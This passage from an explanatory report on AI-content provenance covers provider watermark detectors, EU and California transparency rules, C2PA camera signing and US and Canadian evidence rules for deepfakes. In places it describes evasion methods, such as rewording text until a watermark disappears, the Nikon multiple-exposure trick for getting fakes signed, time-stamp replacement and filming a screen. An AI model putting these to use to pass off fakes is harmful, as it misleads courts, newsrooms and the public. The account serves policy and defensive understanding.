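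Two marks do not help against the reversal attack that Young and colleagues describe, because both would accurately show that an AI tool had processed the genuine photograph.

### Who can run a check at the end of 2026

OpenAI has the most open system for files. Its public web page, Verify, accepts images, audio and PDFs. So does its Content Provenance API for developers, which opened on 31 July 2026 and is free within usage limits. Neither accepts text or video, so somebody with a disputed video can submit only a still or the soundtrack. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the technical guide to the API, audio can be at most 60 seconds long and files can be at most 50 MiB.

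For an image, the API returns one entry for Content Credentials and another for SynthID, with no overall verdict, and the guide tells users to read the entries separately. The `outcome` field is either `detected` or `not_detected`. In the Content Credentials entry, `validation_state` shows whether the manifest is `trusted`, `valid`, `invalid` or `not_present`, and `issuer` gives the name of the company that signed it. The `model` and `generated_at` fields hold the generating model and the time when the mark contains them, but they are often empty for a watermark.

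A hurried reader could easily misread `not_detected`. If another company's generator made a picture and signed it as AI-made, OpenAI's check still returns `not_detected`, because that outcome covers only credentials OpenAI issued. The other company's name may appear just below in the `issuer` field, but a person who wants to pass the picture off as real could post a screenshot cropped to the first line. OpenAI warns that `not_detected` does not prove a human made the content, and that users should not try to infer a prompt, an account or a creator from any result.

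Since October 2026 OpenAI has been adding a text watermark, textGrain, to ChatGPT's answers in the European Union, and API customers anywhere can switch it on. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, an article for the trade site PPC Land, that the company kept the detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". The detector shows only whether it found the watermark, not the user's name or conversation. Limiting access also helps protect the watermark, because someone with unlimited checks could keep rewording a passage until the mark disappeared.

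Anthropic went further with marking because it had no durable way to limit the watermark by region. It marks text from supported Claude models worldwide, and users cannot turn this off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's note *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text*. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the supported models and who may use the detector. Some text may lack a reliable mark, such as text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 when a developer has changed certain sampling settings.

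Google has built a check into the Gemini app, which many people already use. Since late 2025, anyone has been able to upload an image and ask whether Google's AI made it, and the app looks for a SynthID mark. Google later added video. It had already opened a separate detection portal to journalists and researchers who joined a waiting list. Google has also released the text version of SynthID as open-source software, so other developers can mark text with their own keys.

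Meta has mostly contributed code. It published a demonstration of its video watermark in 2024 and has released the software for TextSeal, which lets developers mark and test their own text. The code is useful to a company building a chatbot, but it doesn't help an editor who wants to know whether Meta's assistant wrote a paragraph.

| Disputed item | Provider's check | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
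| Image, audio or PDF that may come from OpenAI | Verify page and API | Anyone, within usage limits |
| Text that may come from ChatGPT | Separate detector | Research, academic and similar institutions, by application |
| File that may come from Claude | Claude Content Checker, which reads Content Credentials | Anyone |
| Text that may come from Claude | Detector in private preview | Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational bodies and EU civil society groups, by application; companies that must check their own Claude output |
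| Image or video that may come from Google | SynthID check in the Gemini app | Anyone with the app |

If *Wired* now received a freelance pitch like Margaux Blanchard's, its editors could apply to Anthropic to have the article checked, but they do not fit OpenAI's description of who may apply for its text detector. Neither company lets accused writers run the test themselves, so someone like Kimberly Gasuras would depend on the platform that accused her or on a journalist willing to take up the case.

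### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a form software can read, so that others can detect it as AI-made or AI-altered. The marking must be effective, robust, reliable and interoperable (usable across different companies' systems), as far as that is technically feasible. Companies may take account of cost and the limits of each type of content. Systems already on the market in August had until December 2026 to comply.

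The Act does not prescribe a technique. The detail is in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which working groups chaired by Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann completed in June 2026. Signing is voluntary and is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act. Signatories must carry out every measure introduced with "will", while those introduced with "encouraged" or "may" are optional. Anthropic puts the number of signatories at around 190.

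Measure 1.1 requires both signed metadata and a watermark for images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF, but only a watermark for loose text. It exempts text under 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, which leaves out most social media posts, product reviews and text messages, where people often argue about whether a bot is writing. The drafters accepted that a mark on text just over the threshold may be less reliable than one on a long document.

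Measure 2.1 requires a free checking tool, open to the public wherever the public may come across the output. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge individuals who use it very heavily, but never the media, regulators, researchers or fact-checkers. The main exception to public access is for text watermarks. Because the results may mislead, a provider can limit the detector to verified experts with a legitimate need until better methods become established. The Code's list of these experts includes media organisations, fact-checkers, regulators and law enforcement, and Anthropic's preview follows it closely. OpenAI has signed too, but it limits eligibility to research, academic and similar institutions and excludes other applications for now, which looks narrower than the commitment.

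The same measure lets users download a signed copy of the result, with a timestamp, an identifier for the detection tool and a code computed from the exact file submitted. This could have helped in several of the earlier disputes. An account like the one that attacked *The New York Times* photograph could not test a screenshot and present the result as a test of the original, because the code would not match the newspaper's file. It would also be hard to invent a result, as someone may have done with the heatmaps of Kouchari's pictures.

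Measure 2.2 lets providers add a classifier to detect their own output after someone has removed the marks. The classifier is optional because the drafters did not think such tools were mature enough to meet the Act's standards. Providers may restrict the results to experts.

The Code does not prescribe the wording of a result, but Measure 2.3 requires it to be clear and easy for ordinary people to understand. It must also show, as far as technically feasible, whether the finding rests on metadata, a watermark, a classifier or something else. A bare verdict like Grok's on the café video would not meet this requirement. If the mark contains further information, the provider has to pass it on. The provider may, but need not, also show how much of the item its system changed and where. Young and colleagues want viewers to have that information as a defence against the reversal attack. OpenAI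 and Anthropic both word positive results cautiously. OpenAI says that one of its tools "likely processed" the content, and Anthropic says that Claude may have generated or processed it.

Measures 3.2 and 4.2 require providers to measure error rates on their own marked output and on other material, across different lengths and subjects, before launch and regularly afterwards. But the Code sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test against their own, and they need not bring in independent experts. A company can therefore meet these commitments without allowing the outside audit that *Watermarks Without Verification* calls for. Requiring providers to publish the threshold in use and the false positive rate for each language and text length would do much to make the error "known" to the people who rely on the result.

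Another gap is that people have to take a picture to each company's checker in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a common access method, a shared detection service, or a public signpost in the content that tells people which detector to use.

California's AI Transparency Act also requires detection tools. The Act, postponed from January to August 2026, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free public tool that lets people check whether the company's system created or altered an image, video or audio recording. The tool must not reveal personal information about whoever made the item. The companies must also put a hidden disclosure in such content and give users the option of a visible one. The Act does not cover text, so it does not help a student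 accused of using AI to write an essay. European law does provide for a detector, but the student probably cannot use it.

### Models that carry no mark

None of this helps with output from a model whose maker does not mark it. The programmer Simon Willison argued in a blog post in August 2024, when OpenAI was holding back a text watermark, that a student determined to cheat could use another company's model. A watermark would therefore be ineffective, he wrote, and would put the company that added it at a disadvantage (Willison, 2024). OpenAI's own survey supported his second point. Nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

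The law has weakened the commercial half of that argument, because a company can no longer legally gain an edge in the European market by leaving marks out. The other half still stands, above all for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Christ, Gunn and colleagues explained in a 2024 paper why the usual text watermarks fail for these models. The software adds the mark as the model chooses words, so people who run the model on their own computers can skip that step. They devised a scheme that puts the mark in the model's output by altering its parameters instead, and proved that nobody can remove the mark under certain assumptions about what an attacker knows. The maker still has to choose to add the mark before release, and models already released without one will remain available.

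The EU Code encourages model makers to build in the watermark. It is more lenient with companies that release systems under open-source licences, which need only warn users in the documentation not to strip metadata, while other signatories must forbid this in their terms.

*Detecting AI fingerprints*, an explainer from the American think tank Brookings, argues that marking does not have to catch everybody, and that a realistic aim is to make evasion harder so that people can identify most AI-made content, which in practice means the output of popular models. It concedes that this will be of limited use when the stakes are high. That seems right for disowned output. Someone who makes a heartwarming animal video for clicks has little reason to install an open-weight model to avoid marking, and the bear cub clip did carry a mark. A litigant forging a witness or a government faking an atrocity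 has a much stronger reason.

The reply does much less for people facing a false AI claim, because an accuser can always say the content came from a model that doesn't mark its output. If nearly all popular models mark their output, viewers may come to treat an unmarked picture as probably genuine. That would help Kouchari, but it would also help any forger who avoids those models.

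## View two: genuine recordings should carry proof of where they came from

Marks on AI output cannot prove that a photograph is genuine, so supporters of the second view want cameras and phones to attach proof of origin to recordings at the moment of capture.

They first argue that a detector can establish little about a real file. Even after three teams of experts had cleared Netanyahu's café clip, a doubter could answer that the forger had used a generator too new for the experts' tools. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors are perhaps 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. Improving the tools doesn't remove the problem, because the more people trust a detector, the more harm its remaining mistakes do. Young and colleagues conclude that only a digital signature on the original file gives trustworthy protection against the claim that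 a real recording is fake.

If a camera has signed a file, anyone who claims that AI made it has to explain how an AI picture obtained that camera's signature. Without a signature, the accuser can just point to an odd-looking finger. AI pictures can obtain camera signatures, as Nikon discovered in 2025, but a claim that this happened is specific enough to investigate.

### How a phone signs a photograph

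Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, sign every JPEG taken with their built-in camera app. Lynch and Hanna (2025) describe the process in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, on Google's security blog. The phone's security chip generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the chip. The phone then uses evidence from its hardware to prove to Google that it is a real device running unmodified software and that the request for a certificate comes from the real camera app. Google then issues a certificate for the public key.

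When the user takes a picture, the app writes and signs a manifest, as an AI image generator does. According to *Content Credentials*, the technical specification from C2PA, the industry coalition behind the standard, a camera's manifest contains details of the device, a small copy of the picture and the usual code computed from the file.

The phone also adds a signed time-stamp, because certificates expire and a verifier needs to know that this one was still valid when the phone used it. Most devices get the time-stamp from a server, but the Pixel has its own secure clock, which works offline as long as the phone stays on. If a photo has no time-stamp, the photographer can add one later, provided the certificate has not yet expired.

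### Edits and checks

Any edit breaks the match between the file and the camera's signature, so the editing software has to add to the record. In an example from C2PA's guidance for developers, a newspaper crops a photojournalist's signed picture and darkens its edges. The software writes a second manifest that names the original photograph as the parent file, lists the two edits and contains a new code for the changed file. It signs this manifest with its own certificate and keeps the camera's manifest alongside it.

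Newspaper readers receive only the cropped picture, so they cannot recompute the camera's code from the original pixels. Under C2PA, the newspaper's software instead checks the original when somebody opens it and stores the result, so readers rely on that software as well as the photographer's camera. If someone crops the picture in a program that does not support credentials, the record has a gap, and whoever signs next vouches for the unrecorded change.

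A verifier starts with the newest manifest and checks the signature, the file's code and the issuer, as it would for an AI-made picture. It also checks that the certificate was in date at the time shown by the time-stamp or, if there is no time-stamp, that it is in date now. It may also check with the issuer whether the certificate has been revoked. It then checks the older manifests in turn.

### Who signs recordings now

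In October 2023 Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign photographs, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Any buyer can use Leica's feature, but other makers started with newsrooms. By August 2025 Sony and Nikon had opened their systems only to news agencies, according to *Google brings Content Credentials to phones for the first time* (2025), and Sony had announced a video camera that signs its footage, the PXW-Z300, also for news organisations. Nikon then extended signing to registered owners of its Z6 III. In May 2026 Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa that use its EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II cameras. The same month Google said it would extend signing to video from Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones, according to JetStream (2026).

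The BBC partnered with Microsoft on Project Origin, one of the two projects from which C2PA grew. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, writes that many news organisations have adopted the standard.

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how many images carry a camera's signature. Young and colleagues expect that most files will have no credentials to check until the standard spreads. The nearest figure is for copyright metadata, which is simpler than a signature. A 2018 study by the company Imatag, cited in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), found such metadata on only 3% of images on the internet.

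### Platforms strip the record

The credentials a camera adds are as easy to lose as those on AI images. C2PA's guidance, linking to a 2019 survey, lists *The New York Times* among publishers that stripped metadata from their pictures. Seven years later, the newspaper had to defend its Tehran photograph.

C2PA's remedy is to store a second copy of the manifest online and find it through a watermark in the picture or a fingerprint computed from it. A reader who finds a shrunken copy on social media could then look up the original record and compare the two pictures by eye. But the shrunken copy is not the file the photographer signed, so the codes do not match. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 justified high confidence, and in all of those the file being checked exactly matched the signed one. They recommend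 that public tools consider showing only such results and that forensic specialists handle the rest. Public tools would therefore not confirm most of the copies that people argue about online.

Still, stripping does less damage here than it does to the marks on AI output, which people passing that output off as genuine want removed. Someone defending a genuine recording wants to keep the proof and often has the original. If Kouchari's camera had signed the raw files he posted, and his editing software had recorded the heavy processing, anyone could have checked both without taking his word for it.

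The law may also help. Under California's AI Transparency Act, as Young and colleagues describe it, large platforms must from January 2027 keep provenance data that follows an established standard, as far as technically feasible, and show users what it reveals about AI tools and cameras. From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and recorders produced for sale in the state must let users add such data. Young and colleagues worry that these rules also cover unsigned metadata, so platforms could display dates and places that anyone can alter.

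### Unsigned recordings become suspect

Jacobo Castellanos of the human rights organisation WITNESS argued in March 2025 that a significant share of online content will never have traceable provenance. Paquin, one of the Microsoft study's co-authors, imagines platforms flagging or favouring files with a verified origin. If that happens, people who film with an old phone will lose reach and credibility for reasons unrelated to what they filmed.

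C2PA's public explainer addresses whether people should distrust media without credentials, and its answer begins with "Maybe". It adds that the coalition does not intend to create a two-tier system and that nobody should judge a file purely on whether it has credentials. But the coalition cannot control how viewers reason, and Google already sorts media into files with verifiable proof of how they were made and files without it. Lynch and Hanna defend this sorting by citing research showing that when only AI content carries a label, people wrongly assume that everything unlabelled is free of AI. That is a good reason not to rely on AI labels alone, but it does not help a bystander whose phone cannot sign its recordings.

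Young and colleagues suggest that once signed files are common, tools should say plainly that they cannot establish a file's provenance and leave people to look for other evidence. They have in mind citizens who record atrocities without access to signing tools. Other evidence is scarcest when only one person was filming, so the exclusion objection is strongest for the recordings that most need support.

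### Witnesses may be exposed

WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026) describes the launch of a report on surveillance risks in Content Credentials. The report sets out seven scenarios of abuse. The metadata, certificates and identity statements that make a recording credible can also reveal who made it. WITNESS lists journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers among the people most at risk.

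The core standard doesn't require a name, and a human rights group can remove details about the person who filmed before it passes on signed footage. But a camera that signs every picture with the same key links them all, so a photograph that someone posts anonymously can lead to one posted under their real name. The Pixel avoids this by using each key for only one picture. Google also issues the certificates without a user account and promises not to log internet addresses. These measures reduce the risk for Pixel users, but other manufacturers don't have to adopt them.

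Technical design also cannot stop a government from demanding more. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes the WITNESS report's warning that a state could require credentials to include identity, or require content to have credentials before it can be distributed. Under this view, the safest policy is therefore to keep signing optional, so some genuine recordings will always lack signatures.

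Protecting privacy can also weaken the proof. Google leaves a Pixel photo's location outside the part of the file that the signature covers, which the standard allows so that people can remove the location later. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) replaced the location in one such photo with a false one, and an approved verifier displayed it without detecting the change. The standard also makes it optional to ask the issuer whether a certificate has been revoked, a choice that mattered in the Nikon case, because the request can reveal which file someone is checking.

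### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon released photo signing for the Z6 III on 27 August 2025. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found that he could take a picture from a camera that lacked signing, copy it onto the Z6 III's memory card, and combine it with a new shot using the multiple-exposure function. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that the new shot could be a plain black frame, and that the camera then signed the combined image as its own. Horshack did not have to break any encryption. He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

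Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September, suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. The email, reproduced in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), told customers that the credentials on their existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Photographers who had signed genuine work in those weeks lost their proof, as did any forgers. Cameras that already held a certificate could still sign pictures until their owners next connected them to Nikon's service.

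Revocation works only if verifiers check for it, and PetaPixel reported that the available tools did not do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his fakes failed. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025 and report that, months later, one approved verifier, Adobe's, still accepted the signature on a fake. Another rejected it, and neither displayed the revocation.

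Under the standard, a signature remains valid if a trusted time-stamp shows that it was made before the revocation. This protects genuine pictures if someone later steals the key. But the Nikon flaw was there from the first day, so even a careful verifier would accept a time-stamped fake unless Nikon backdated the revocation to the launch. Golaszewski and colleagues also found that an attacker can replace a time-stamp without verifiers noticing.

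They conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. Genuine files can also fail validation. A picture from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file was unchanged. Version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Young and colleagues, who favour signing, also think an ordinary offline camera cannot support high confidence unless it has secure hardware. The standard now records a security level in each certificate, and the Pixel camera app has the highest level so far. A newsroom should therefore treat a valid signature as strong support for a picture and check separately whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.

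### Filming a screen

Even a flawless camera will sign whatever is in front of its lens. Someone can film an AI video playing on a good monitor and get a valid signature on a recording of a scene that never happened. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that the signature does not certify that the signed statements are true.

Supporters can reply that the signature has narrowed the dispute. If the camera is sound, the remaining ways to fake the recording are to stage the scene or film a screen, and a second camera or a witness can help rule those out. But this persuades only people who trust the signer. Viewers who thought Israel's government was hiding Netanyahu's death would have had little reason to trust a signature from the government's own camera.

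### What AI labs would have to do

Under this view, AI companies should preserve proof of origin that others have attached to a file. According to IPTC, Measure 1.2 of the EU's code of practice commits signatories to keep existing metadata markings when their systems transform a file, as far as this is technically feasible and open standards make the markings recognisable. For a signed photograph, that means keeping the camera's manifest and adding a new one that identifies the photograph as the parent and states what the AI tool did. If an image tool instead saved a new file marked only as AI-made, a news picture with a valid history would look like AI output.

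Google Photos shows that this is practical. When someone edits a photo that has valid credentials, the app adds the change to the existing record, whether the person cropped the picture or used an AI tool such as Magic Eraser. C2PA's guidance also distinguishes a picture that someone opens and edits, which is the parent of the result, from one that someone gives a generator as a starting point, which counts only as an input. A lab that confuses the two could make an invented scene look like a retouched photograph, or the reverse.

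Even if a chatbot only resizes a signed photograph or converts it to another format, the camera's signature no longer matches the file, though the picture looks the same. The standard has an entry for such conversions, so the chatbot's software could record them and keep the link to the original. Outsiders can test whether it does by uploading a signed picture, asking for a small change and inspecting the returned file.

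Even with accurate records, someone can paste AI-made pixels into a photograph using software that doesn't record where the pixels came from. If a genuine photograph has no credentials, Google Photos adds them only when the user edits it with AI, which leaves the picture open to a reversal attack.

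## View three: courts and editors should weigh all the evidence

A watermark match shows that an AI tool processed a file, and a camera's signature shows which device produced one. If a tenant has a recording of her landlord threatening her, and the landlord says AI cloned his voice, the recording may have neither mark. Supporters of the third view hold that whether he made the threat is a question of fact like any other, which courts and editors already know how to answer.

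Courts have long had to decide whether someone forged the signature on a will or whether a letter came from its supposed author. They hear from people who were present, compare the item with others, trace who held it and listen to experts. They can consider a watermark or a signed record alongside this evidence and give it as much weight as it deserves in the case. This approach also works where the other two views offer little help, for instance with a bystander's unsigned video or a fake from a model that adds no mark.

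The third view also requires more effort from accusers. Typing "that's AI" takes a few seconds, but BOOM needed five days to publish an expert answer about Netanyahu's café clip. If accusers must first give a reason specific to the item, most such accusations fail before anyone has to spend days rebutting them.

### The low bar in Rule 901

In American federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an item to produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" of authenticity. The judge doesn't have to believe that the item is genuine, only that a reasonable jury could find it so. The jury then sees the item and decides for itself.

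Rule 901(b) gives examples of how to meet this standard. The most common is testimony from a witness with knowledge, so the tenant could testify that she made the recording on her phone and that the voice is her landlord's. The party offering the evidence can also show that a process or system produces accurate results, which is useful for automatic equipment. Under Rule 902, some items, such as newspapers and certified computer records, need no witness to authenticate them.

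The bar for admitting evidence is low because judging it is mostly left to the jury. The landlord's lawyer can cross-examine the tenant, call an expert and argue that the recording is fake. Rebecca Delfino (2025), a law professor who has proposed a new rule to the federal judiciary, objects that witness testimony and metadata checks may not be enough to detect AI manipulation.

### What draft Rule 901(c) would change

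The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes amendments, has drafted a Rule 901(c) for such disputes. The committee's chair, federal judge Jesse Furman, set out the text in the May 2026 *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026).

Under the draft, the landlord would normally have to notify the tenant before trial that he intended to present evidence of fabrication. He would then have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated all or part of the recording. If he could say only that voice cloning exists, the judge would hold no inquiry and the ordinary low standard would apply. The committee explains in its note that a proponent should not have to begin by showing, for every recording, that it is not a deepfake.

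Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has suggested what the challenger might use. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, a consultant's essay on the committee's papers, lists the eight grounds in Capra's September memo:

- missing or anomalous metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression artefacts
- a copy offered without the original file
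- gaps in the record of who held the file, which gave someone a chance to tamper with it
- glitches in the sound or its synchronisation
- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools
- independent evidence that contradicts the item

As Brinsa points out, at most two of these concern what a person can see or hear in the item. Phone records showing that no call took place might help the landlord more than an argument about how his voice sounds.

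If he met this requirement, the tenant would have to persuade the judge that the recording is more likely than not authentic, which is a heavier burden than she has now. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that it is genuine, but that reasonable jurors could put the chance above half. The judge would send the recording to the jury under the present rule but exclude it under the draft.

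The tenant's testimony alone would not ordinarily be enough at this stage. The committee reasons in its note that a witness with knowledge may sincerely believe a deepfake is real. That makes sense for a friend who recognises the landlord's voice, but much less for the tenant, who held the phone and knows whether the conversation happened. The doubt about her concerns her honesty, which juries usually decide.

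The tenant would therefore need other supporting evidence. The law firm Quinn Emanuel mentions metadata, records of who held the file, expert testimony and other corroboration in its description of an earlier proposal with the same two steps, by the retired judge Paul Grimm and the professor Maura Grossman. The tenant could hand over the phone with the original file on it, or have a neighbour who overheard the threat testify. If she persuaded the judge, the landlord could still tell the jury that the recording was fake.

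Several of Capra's grounds are also common in genuine files. Messaging apps often strip metadata and compress video, and a witness may have lost the phone that held the original. A judge who did not know this might make a bystander meet the higher standard because of an app's routine processing. The draft leaves the judge to decide how much a missing original or a compression artefact proves.

Rule 901(c) would apply to specific items, so it would not directly address a lawyer who encourages the jury to distrust all recordings. The committee thinks judges can already stop this. Rule 403 lets them exclude evidence that would mainly confuse or prejudice a jury. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the case. In 2021 a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for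 the defendant because the defence lawyer had told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

### Why the committee is holding the draft back

Furman's report says that an amendment is not warranted for now, because few courts have had to deal with a possible deepfake. The committee relied partly on a January 2026 survey of federal judges by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency. According to Brinsa, 931 judges replied, a response rate of 45%, and 15 of them (1.6%) said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Most of the 15 had seen this only once.

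The committee drafted the rule anyway because amending the federal rules takes years and the technology moves faster. It wants a text ready to propose if the existing rules prove inadequate. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* describes the committee doing the same in 2025. But the committee has never published Rule 901(c) for public comment, which an amendment normally requires, so even a finished text could not take effect quickly.

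In May the committee also decided to consult technical experts at its autumn meeting, including on whether the rule was needed and whether it should cover all AI or only generative AI. It met in Boston on 15 October 2026 and began with a panel on deepfakes. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not expect science to provide a way to detect AI images. She added that no single check covers every company's output, because each company has a separate watermark. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic media.

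Both have worked on Content Credentials, so they have a professional interest in the idea that courts will need provenance. They also know the technology well, and Anderson acknowledged the limits of her own company's tools, saying that watermarking would never become completely reliable. The other panellists included two university deepfake specialists, Hany Farid and V.S. Subrahmanian, and James Horan of the American standards agency NIST.

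The meeting did not produce a rule, and five days later Brinsa still described Rule 901(c) as a working draft the committee had not approved. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their AI rules, amid worries about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI.

### Whether courts need a new rule

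In 2024 Grimm thought the judiciary was right to be cautious but would still need to change the rules in some way. He told Law360 in *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that courts had always seen fake evidence, but "never fake evidence that so many people could produce so convincingly". Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* reports that a majority of judges in the Federal Judicial Center survey favoured a rule.

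The main argument for a new rule is that the present one relies too heavily on jurors. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University make this argument in a forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). They say the rules assume, without saying so, that judges and juries can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. If judges and juries can't, sending a doubtful recording to the jury does little to protect anyone.

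Opponents reply that judges already have the powers they need. Richard Sullivan, a judge on the committee, said in 2024 that he was not sure deepfakes were the crisis people had described. Under existing law, courts have ordered Elon Musk to answer questions about his recorded statements and dismissed the *Mendones* case over a fake witness. Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact in the Face of AI* says that attempts to exploit the liar's dividend have failed in court.

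The survey supports part of this reply. *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*, a summary by the litigation services company Esquire Solutions, reports that an objection consisting only of the word "deepfake" would fail in most federal courtrooms. Judges already do informally what the first half of Rule 901(c) would require. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice, asks the committee to consider whether it needs the new rules.

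Those who want a rule can answer that the figure of 15 counts only challenges, so it leaves out fakes that went unnoticed. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to get a person indicted. The government later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the docket, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The rules committee learned of the case because a judge mentioned it in the survey. Nobody has established that AI made the material.

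The survey also did not cover state courts. A Virginia judge told the news site Law.com that family cases have become a hotbed for fabricated images.

The Texas case is some evidence that fakes can go unnoticed, but weaker evidence that Rule 901(c) would catch them. The federal evidence rules do not apply to grand juries, which issue indictments, and the draft rule helps only someone who already has evidence of fabrication. It would mainly matter later in a case, when a challenger has good evidence but the item might still reach the jury under the present low bar. Both sides mostly accept that an accusation without evidence should fail. They disagree about whether, when the challenger has good evidence, a judge should apply a stricter test before the jury sees the item.

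The case for the judge is strongest when a single recording could convict someone, because jurors may find a vivid fake hard to disregard. But the stricter test would also exclude some genuine recordings, especially those with only one witness. With so few reported disputes, waiting seems defensible, provided the committee also asks state judges what they are seeing.

### When a detector's score is the evidence

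If an expert presents a detector's result to the jury, Rule 702 applies, and the party offering it must show that the result is more likely than not the product of reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The landlord's lawyer could instead ask an assistant to upload the tenant's recording to a commercial classifier and print out the score. It is not clear that Rule 702 covers this, because the assistant offers no expert opinion.

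The committee's draft Rule 707 would close this gap. AI output offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's requirements if the same conclusion from a human witness would have to meet them. The rule would surely cover a statement that a recording is 95% likely to be AI-made. The landlord would have to give reasonable notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

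According to the explanatory note, judges should consider whether a system's training data and validation tests resemble the item in dispute. A classifier trained on studio-quality English speech, for example, might not be reliable for a compressed phone recording in Spanish. Judges should also look at what records the system keeps or deletes and whether anyone can reproduce the result, which may be impossible if the company has since replaced the model. The other factors are whether independent evaluators have tested the system and whether the opposing party can get access to it.

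AI companies' watermark detectors might do poorly on those last two points, because outsiders cannot inspect the versions the companies run. But Rule 707 might not cover every such tool. It defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, but checking a digital signature is closer to arithmetic than to prediction.

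The draft's title refers to evidence presented "at trial", and Rule 104(a) frees judges from most evidence rules when they decide whether to admit something. A judge conducting a Rule 901(c) inquiry could therefore probably consider a classifier score that the jury would not be allowed to see. Neither draft would require the judge to ask for the classifier's error rate first.

Rule 707 has made no more progress than Rule 901(c). The committee published an earlier version in August 2025 that covered "machine-generated" evidence, and most commenters thought the term too broad. The committee narrowed the rule to AI in May 2026 but decided not to publish the revised text for comment yet.

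### Utah and Canada

State courts write their own evidence rules. In January 2025 the Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) listed its versions of Rules 707 and 901 as "in draft", seven months before the federal committee published its first Rule 707. Judges elsewhere can meanwhile use informal guidance. Thomson Reuters describes two bench cards, or short reference guides, that its institute published with the National Center for State Courts. They are based on a distinction between evidence that a party acknowledges was made by AI, such as an accident reconstruction, and AI-made evidence that a party presents as authentic.

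Canada has so far relied on existing law. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), a Canadian lawyer's summary, describes non-binding guidance for judges on how established principles apply. Under the guidance, judges should not dismiss the possibility of a deepfake, but a challenger needs evidence, such as an unexplained edit, a missing original or somebody's motive to fabricate.

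The guidance cites two Ontario decisions from 2025. In *R. v. Medow* the court acknowledged that deepfakes are getting better, but it dismissed unsupported claims that someone had altered police body-camera footage. In *R. v. Cheng* the court agreed that the possibility of manipulated electronic records was a reason to weigh the exhibits carefully.

Under Canadian guidance, judges are to treat authentication, reliability and weight as separate questions. A judge may find a recording authentic enough to admit but give it little weight because nobody can explain where it came from. The guidance also distinguishes a file from the scene it shows. Storage logs may show that nobody changed a file after it was saved, but they cannot show that the recorded scene was real. Likewise, a digital signature on a photograph of a screen cannot show that what was on the screen was real.

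Lee considers the advice on witnesses among the most practical. Judges should ask who is taking responsibility for the recording and listen for careful phrases such as "I have no reason to doubt it", which may mean the witness only received the file from someone else. A recording that no witness can vouch for may still be admitted, but it can carry less weight.

The guidance is more direct about detectors than the American drafts. It says commercial tools are useful for screening but not reliable enough to settle whether something is real, especially high-quality video. A party that relies on one should have an expert explain its method and error rates. The guidance also encourages early disclosure and the preservation of original files, which would let both sides examine the originals instead of compressed copies.

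### How a newsroom checks a video

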